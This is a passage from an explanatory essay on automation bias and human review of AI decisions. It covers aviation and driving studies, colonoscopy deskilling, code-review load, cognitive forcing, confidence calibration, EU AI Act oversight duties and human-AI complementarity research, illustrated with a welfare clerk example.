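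Warning lights by the runway showed three reds and then four as the plane sank too low. The crew noticed the problem at about 200 feet but didn't try to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet, by which point the plane could no longer climb away. The NTSB attributed their poor monitoring of the airspeed to "expectancy, increased workload, fatigue, and automation reliance".

Bainbridge had recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. The autothrottle hadn't broken down, but it had stopped doing what the pilots relied on it to do. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the investigators also listed Boeing's inadequate documentation of these complex systems as a contributing factor. With so many causes, it is hard to say how much of the accident was due to reliance on automation. Accident reports also leave out the flights on which a pilot noticed a similar problem in time.

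Experiments can include people who noticed a problem as well as those who missed it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it.

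The researchers, most of whom worked for Volvo, had explained the system's limits to drivers and told them they were responsible for supervising it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Neither the instructions nor the reminders prevented these crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

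The 28% probably overstates the risk on a real road. It includes collisions with a bag, which some drivers may have thought harmless, and people on a test track may assume nobody will let them get hurt. But the result shows that a supervisor can look at a problem without responding to it. An office that logs whether clerks open each file would therefore learn little about whether they check the program's work.

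Other supervisors stop looking. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its backup driver was watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue*, an introduction to research on systems that monitor drivers. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* adds that people's minds wander during monotonous driving even without a phone, and that someone whose attention has drifted needs time to work out what is happening, which an emergency may not allow.

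Reliance may also build up in office work. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) describes his research comparing AI tools that give direct answers with tools that help people think a problem through. People who got direct answers relied on the AI more over time. When it later gave them wrong guidance, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no sample sizes or error rates, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

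Spatola thinks that time pressure and productivity targets make this worse, since a clerk who questions the program loses time and rarely finds anything.

### Do people lose the skill to take over?

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, after its autopilot suddenly disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigators, the disconnection came after ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The pilots then destabilised the plane with their control inputs, and didn't connect the loss of speed information with the procedure for it. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the investigators blamed the excessive inputs on "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", and said a lack of training in high-altitude handling had made matters worse.

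The accident fits Bainbridge's point that people need practice for the moment when they take over. But the pilots may never have had the skill they needed, so the accident isn't good evidence that automation destroyed it.

The best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months after.

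*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were otherwise alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more people per 1,000.

Nobody assigned patients at random, so the second group may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time, and something else may have changed between the two periods. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they couldn't account for any they hadn't recorded.

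Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
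|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would not help the welfare office much, because a clerk who uses the program every day is in the Polish doctors' position. If the program breaks down, she will have had no time to recover any skill she has lost.

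The Norwegian study could also have missed a real loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough for their skills to decline. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and more than a year of extra practice may have hidden a decline. Three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The doctors judged the size of the polyps by eye, while the Polish study counted adenomas.

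Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after their hospital introduced it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, though they might have improved over three years anyway. One observational study found a loss of skill and two later ones did not, so the loss is a reasonable worry but far from established.

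People who start out with AI may never acquire the skill. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports an experiment with an AI tutor in chess clubs. Students who could ask for help at any time improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those who got help only at times the system selected. Both groups had AI, so how it gave help seems to have mattered a great deal.

### Reviewing code written by AI

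Software companies are now testing, on a large scale, how much work people can review. A developer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague checks before anyone merges it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, and by then it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

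Human review didn't keep pace with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The table converts these shares into rough counts, starting from 100 pull requests.

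| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The company's employees did more reviewing than before, but the number of changes that no colleague had looked at grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, since a reviewer has nothing to write about a change with no faults.

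Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, as the share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Bainbridge recommended this kind of automated monitoring for rare faults, but she also asked who notices when the alarm fails. That question applies to AI reviewers too, especially if they make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code.

A study by He and colleagues found little sign that reviewers were approving AI-written code without proper scrutiny because they trusted it. The study compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size. After the target, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to receive a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. The reviewers seem to have had too much code to read, whether AI or people wrote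 it.

So far the weaker review hasn't caused any visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call these measures coarse because they miss undiscovered faults and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The illustrative reviewer's results could also get worse, since her office won't notice how little she catches until the machine makes more mistakes. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so results elsewhere may differ.

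Reviewers elsewhere also report more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. Many reviewers use AI to cope. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. This saves time, but a reviewer who reads an AI's explanation first may miss what it leaves out. However, 89% said they checked whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid.

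Agents can now write and submit code changes, so approving a pull request can mean approving an agent's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

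The review rate for "fleet operators", who run many agents at once, fell below 30%. These contributors already received less review than most in early 2024, before such agents were in use, when their rate was only about 50%. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little responsibility for the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Ideally, the opposite would happen, since newcomers are less likely to know what a change might break.

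An agent may also ask for permission before individual actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email. If it asks 100 times a day and 99 of the requests are harmless, someone who approves them all without reading will be right 99% of the time. A careful person would approve nearly as many, so a manager can't tell from the approval rate whether anyone is reading the requests. A mistaken approval may be permanent, because a sent email can't be undone the way a bad pull request often can.

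## What makes people rely on machines more accurately?

If a manager who worries that clerks approve everything told them to be more suspicious of the program, they would catch more of its mistakes but probably also reject more of its correct recommendations. If a warning made the clerk in the earlier example catch five of the program's ten mistakes instead of three, but reject ten correct recommendations instead of four, the office would get 85 of its 100 claims right instead of 89.

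The same sum works for any remedy. Suppose the machine is right in a share a of cases. If a remedy raises people's accuracy by x where the machine is wrong and lowers it by y where the machine is right, then

change in overall accuracy = (1 − a)x − ay

If a program is right 90% of the time, a remedy improves people's overall accuracy only if they gain more than nine points on the cases the program gets wrong for every point they lose on the cases it gets right. Researchers often report only x.

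### Deciding before seeing the advice

Someone who sees the machine's answer first may never work out their own. Designers try to prevent this with "cognitive forcing", which makes people stop and think before they can accept the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements.

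Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. The forcing designs made participants decide first, wait, or click to ask for the suggestion, while other participants saw it at once. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient.

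| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues didn't measure under-reliance, but the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. The designs therefore raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five where the AI was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out.

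The three forcing designs performed about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is the best of them. On the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, the drop in over-reliance from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant. The designs also mainly helped people who said they enjoyed thinking hard.

Later tests of having people decide before seeing the AI's answer have had mixed results. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first seems to have made them follow the advice less without helping them tell good advice from bad. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports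 research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to the AI when its answer came first, but this is harmful only if the answer is wrong.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

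People who have already answered a question correctly may still switch to a machine's wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions both unaided and with a language model's help. When their unaided answer was right and the model was wrong, they resisted the model's answer 64.6% of the time. When their unaided answer was wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. They therefore gave up right answers about as often as they kept wrong ones, roughly a third of the time in each case. Their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help.

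Asking the welfare clerk to write down her own figure first seems worthwhile on claims where she knows a lot that the program doesn't. On routine sums, it would take up her time on every claim and might lead her to reject more correct figures.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Explanations often make a machine's advice more convincing without helping people see whether its reasoning is sound. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike. This reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, while the forcing designs seem to do the reverse. Raees and Papangelis list several studies in which explanations, including those that pointed to similar examples or to the features behind a recommendation, had no effect on appropriate reliance.

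Explanations help when they make the answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. Participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a hard maze yourself, but it saves almost no time on an easy one.

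If a housing program explained a refusal with a fluent paragraph about how it weighed the claimant's circumstances, the clerk would have to redo most of the work to check it. If the program instead wrote "income £310 a week, from the payslip of 14 March" and showed the payslip beside it, she could check the figure in ten seconds. This should make her less likely to accept an incorrect figure or reject a correct one. It wouldn't help her notice that the program never used a letter about a disabled child, because the explanation wouldn't mention the letter.

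A partial explanation, which leaves people to work out the rest, is a compromise between explaining and forcing people to think for themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. In both tasks a full solution is easy to check, so there was little reason to hide any of it.

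### Confidence and calibration

A program could also tell the clerk how sure it is, so that she knows where to look harder. This depends on calibration, meaning that the program's stated confidence matches how often it is right:

probability that the output is right, given stated confidence c = c

If the program assigns 90% confidence to each of 200 claims, it should be right on about 180 of them. If it is right on only 140, it is overconfident, and a clerk who believes the 90% figure will check too little.

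A program's confidence figure can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose two programs each decide 1,000 claims and get 900 right. The first reports 90% confidence on every claim. The second reports 98% on 800 claims, of which it gets 784 right, and 58% on the other 200, of which it gets 116 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps the clerk, because 84 of its 100 mistakes are among the 200 claims it rated at 58%.

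To improve on an AI's decisions, a person also has to know something it doesn't. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, 2020), people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Showing them the AI's confidence helped them match their trust to its reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. They tended to find the same cases hard as the AI did, so they had little to add when it was unsure.

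How a system expresses doubt also affects how much people rely on it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites evidence that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." make people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the effect varies with the wording. A percentage can seem more precise than it is. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* argues that a teacher who sees "AI content: 87%" on a detection report may anchor on the number before reading the essay. An office should therefore check that confidence figures are well calibrated on its own past claims before showing them to clerks, and check again after each update.

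### The 2026 nudge trial

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of displayed confidence in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their earlier trial, errors in ChatGPT's advice had lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points. In the new trial, 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosis diagnosed six written cases and could consult ready-made recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the treatment group also saw two cues.

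The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a confidence rating for the particular case, with a traffic light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

| Colour | Average confidence of the three models |
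|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 95% and 60% would average 83% and turn the light red. A low rating from one model could therefore trigger the warning. Even a green light came with a standard safety notice.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

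This headline result combines cases with wrong and right recommendations, so we can't tell from it whether the cues made physicians reject good advice. If each case counts equally, any two effects, one for each kind of case, that average 7.6 would fit. The table shows three invented possibilities and what each would mean in a clinic where only 5% of recommendations were wrong.

| Change on wrong recommendations | Change on right recommendations | Average in the trial | Average with 5% wrong |
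|---|---|---|---|
| +10.2 | +5 | +7.6 | +5.3 |
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +20.2 | −5 | +7.6 | −3.7 |

So the same cues could help a great deal in the trial but do harm in ordinary use. Still, in the trial, where half the advice was wrong, they did more good than harm overall. That is better evidence than most remedies have, because the result includes any harm from physicians rejecting good advice.

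The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would be in a clinic. ChatGPT hadn't made these errors itself, so the three models had a good chance of spotting them. The models might share ChatGPT's own mistakes, as the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests often did, and the light would then turn orange or green beside a wrong diagnosis. Physicians who had learned to trust the light might be worse off than without it.

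Because physicians in the treatment group got both cues together, we don't know which one worked. The traffic light also drew on other models' outputs, so the benefit may have come from better information rather than greater care. A clinic that wants to copy the nudge should first test its lights on real mistakes.

### Training and planted errors

Neither of Qazi's trials tested training, because all the physicians in both had taken a course on AI. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared different instructions for people doing a simulated flight task alone or in pairs. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Someone who knows about the bias can decide to check a warning before acting on it, but has nothing to check when no warning appears. Working in pairs didn't reduce either kind of error,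 so adding a second clerk who watches the same screen may achieve little.

People may learn more from seeing a machine fail than from a lecture. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Checking more takes time, but unlike general distrust, it doesn't make people reject correct advice.

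An office can continue this training on the job by planting errors among the real cases. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and then tells the screener whether they caught the fake. This is meant to keep threats from becoming so rare that screeners stop noticing them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

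Planted errors can also lead people to override more correct recommendations. Suppose the clerk gives each file a suspicion score and overrides the program above a threshold. If 0.2% of recommendations are really wrong, she would catch about six of the 20 mistakes in 10,000 claims and override two correct recommendations. If planted errors led her to act as though 5% were wrong, she would catch 14 of the 20 but override about 65 correct recommendations, without getting any better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. The change would be worthwhile only if missing a mistake did about eight times as much harm as a wrong override, or if a suspicious file led her to check the payslip instead of overriding the program.

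Planted errors are perhaps more valuable as a measurement. If the office plants 20 errors and the clerk catches four, she is catching about 20% of errors like these, although with so few the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. The office should also record how often she rejects recommendations it knows to be correct, or she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It also has to remove each planted error before a family is sent the wrong letter.

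### What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Legislators often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
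- "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, the organisation using a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

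The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so in an EU country it could cover the welfare office's program. The office would still have time to prepare. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

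Article 14 is unusual in mentioning automation bias, but being aware of the bias does little to prevent it. People whom Skitka and colleagues had taught about it still missed problems that the machine didn't flag. The article also sets no minimum share of mistakes that an overseer has to catch.

Ben Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that most people can't provide the oversight these policies assume. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell which is which. The policies then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe, so that an agency can adopt it without fixing it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to give evidence that their proposed oversight works, and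 to submit both to public review before they start using the algorithm.

Jones (2015) had reached a similar conclusion from five case studies in *The Ironies of Automation Law*. She argued that laws that simply add a person to an automated process, or remove one, tend to backfire because they ignore how people and machines depend on each other.

Green seems right that an agency shouldn't assume its reviewers can catch mistakes, but the evidence doesn't show that they never can. In the nudge trial, physicians' reasoning improved overall, and an error is easy to see when a payslip is beside the program's figure. The planted-error test could supply the evidence Green asks for. If an office's clerks failed it, the office could no longer claim that human review made its program safe.

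These duties can also harm reviewers. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame despite having little control over what happened, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, where much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

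The 2018 Uber crash shows a similar pattern. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the backup driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been watching television and deserved some blame, but the NTSB also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the known risk that they would become complacent.

### Appeal, dignity and accountability

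Defenders of human review can accept all of this and reply that review has purposes besides catching mistakes. A claimant who has lost her benefit may want someone to hear her explanation, give her reasons, and answer for the decision, even if the program is more accurate than any clerk.

The reply works only if the reviewer can change the result. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser argue in *Strange Loops* (2019) that when a person appears to be involved but a machine has full control, the false appearance can injure people's dignity and deprive them of a meaningful chance to contest a decision. It also makes it harder for the public to debate whether they want full automation. The woman in hospital who explains her absence to a clerk is worse off in this respect if nobody has told her that the clerk can't restart her payments.

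European data protection law tries to exclude this kind of review. It gives people extra protection against important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote official guidance from 2018 that doesn't count a token gesture as human involvement and requires the reviewer to have "the authority and competence to change the decision".

Reviewers with authority and competence can do little without time. Someone who reviews 500 outputs in an eight-hour day has 58 seconds for each, which isn't enough to listen to a claimant. If 3% of claimants contested their decisions and the office let the program's other decisions stand, the same reviewer could spend 32 minutes on each of the 15 contested claims. But people who are ill, frightened or unable to read the decision letter may not appeal, so the office would still have to contact some of the people who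 didn't.

The reviewer also needs the original documents and permission to consider new ones, and should write reasons the claimant can challenge. The office should record how long the reviewer had and what the file contained, so that it can hold the right people accountable. A clerk who ignored a payslip she had time to read is partly responsible for the mistake, but her manager should answer for it if the clerk was given 58 seconds and no payslip.

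## Does a person with a machine do better than either alone, and how should work be divided?

A reviewer may make a program's decisions worse, even with plenty of time and all the documents. In experiments, people and AI systems working together have on average done worse than the better of the two alone, although the results depend a lot on which was better to begin with.

### What have experiments found?

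*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| People and AI together, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
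| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, on tasks with set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, on creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with the AI's help, but where the AI was stronger than they were, they would have done even better by leaving the work to it. The gain on creative tasks, such as writing, comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although results were significantly better on creative tasks than on choices between set options.

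Comparing a person and machine together with the better of the two alone is a demanding test. Luck may have helped whichever scored higher in the experiment, and an office that has never tested its clerks against its program wouldn't know which to pick.

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People usually move only part of the way towards advice, so someone who is worse than the AI will tend to end up somewhere between their own level and the AI's. That explains the losses but not the gains. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They cite an experiment that used the same AI accuracy and the same pool of participants for different tasks:

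| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The experiments in the 2024 review were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most of the AI in them was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether people improved on what the AI did by itself.

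AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company also checked 30 papers and found no wrong figures, though models from different companies can share errors. The papers had to pass peer review first, so many probably tested models that companies have since replaced. If newer models are better than people at more tasks, the shortfall may have grown.

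Reviews of clinical studies reach similar conclusions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies and found that AI could help clinicians, but that the two together rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone, though they call the evidence preliminary. Doctors do perform better with a language model than without one. Feuerriegel (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, puts the gain at 0.20 across 15 studies with 498 physicians.

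There are exceptions, where a person and a machine together do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order, with help from a standard formula and a language model. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, people using only the formula and the model using the formula without a person.

### What does complementarity need?

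A person and a machine can do better together than either does alone only if one is often right where the other is wrong and somebody can tell which one to believe. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) builds a theory on these two conditions.

In the earlier example, the clerk gets 80 of 100 claims right and the program gets 90, with a yes-or-no answer for each claim. The table shows two ways their mistakes could overlap, and how many claims the office would get right under different ways of settling disagreements.

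| | Mistakes mostly differ | Mistakes mostly the same |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 79 |
| Only the program right | 18 | 11 |
| Only the clerk right | 8 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 9 |
| **Right if the office always follows the program** | 90 | 90 |
| **Right if the clerk tosses a coin when they disagree** | 85 | 85 |
| **Right if she settles 80% of disagreements correctly** | 93 | 89 |
| **Right if she settles all of them correctly** | 98 | 91 |

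If the clerk and the machine make mostly the same mistakes, the office gains only one claim, even if the clerk judges perfectly which answer to trust. If their mistakes differ, the office could gain eight, but it will lose five if the clerk can't tell which answer is right.

Let m be the number of claims that only the program gets right, h the number that only the clerk gets right, and s the share of disagreements that she settles correctly. Then

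change compared with the program alone = s(m + h) − m

This is positive only if s is greater than m/(m + h), which is another form of the threshold for overriding the program. The clerk has to settle more than 69% of disagreements correctly if the clerk and the program mostly make different mistakes, and more than 92% if they mostly make the same ones.

The same calculation gives rough estimates for the birds and the hotel reviews, assuming that every question had two possible answers and that people's errors were independent of the AI's. On birds, people settled about 86% of disagreements correctly and needed 61% to beat the better of the two working alone. On hotel reviews, they settled about 60% correctly and needed 69%. By these estimates, they failed on the reviews both because they were worse at telling whether they or the AI was right and because the better of the two was further ahead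 of the other.

The table assumes that the final answer is one of the two original ones. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are more than two options, a person and an AI may settle on an answer that neither proposed at first.

### A quiz with AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, the people on a team first agreed on their own answer. They then saw suggestions from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

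| | Correct |
|---|---|
| The people's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Either agent, always picking a correct one if there was one | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than if they had chosen perfectly between the two agents. In 5.5% of cases, they reached a right answer that none of the people or agents had started with.

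The quiz gave people and AI systems an unusually good chance to complement each other, because its writers had looked for questions on which the two would have different strengths, and the players were experts. The best of the 16 agents got about 80% of the study's questions right, so a team that could have used it every time might have done nearly as well without any people.

Gor and colleagues measured both kinds of reliance error. People gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time and failed to take a right suggestion 3.9% of the time. When people and agents disagreed, using the agents' confidence scores to choose between their answers worked about as well as chance. People were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited specific clues from the question, which fits the earlier evidence on explanations that are easy to check.

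People failed to switch 64.5% of the time when one agent agreed with their wrong answer and the other was right. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but siding with two answers against one is often sensible, and the figure covers only cases where doing so was a mistake. Whether people were biased depends on how much the agreeing agent's answer should have reassured them, which depends on whether that agent had evidence they lacked.

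### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the clerk doubts a claim after reading a letter from a landlord, and the program, which was given the same letter, recommends refusal. If she treats the recommendation as an independent reason to refuse, she counts the letter twice. Economists call this correlation neglect. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) reports that Amine Bennouna, who has studied it in people working with AI, compares it to an echo chamber.

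Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out the theory, and Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extended it and applied it to data. In their model, the person and the AI each hold some pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Someone who ignores the overlap completely decides by the sign of

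person's evidence + β × AI's evidence

Each kind of evidence is a number, positive if it favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no". The parameter β measures the person's trust in the AI. They take the AI's evidence at face value when β is 1 and discount it when β is lower.

A sufficiently weak AI will make such a person less accurate whenever the overlap, λ, is greater than 1 − β/2, which is a half when β is 1. For example, if the clerk is right 76.0% of the time alone, the program is right 69% of the time, and she already has nine-tenths of its evidence, the model predicts that the program's help will lower her accuracy to 75.3%. Even using its evidence perfectly would raise her accuracy to only 76.1%.

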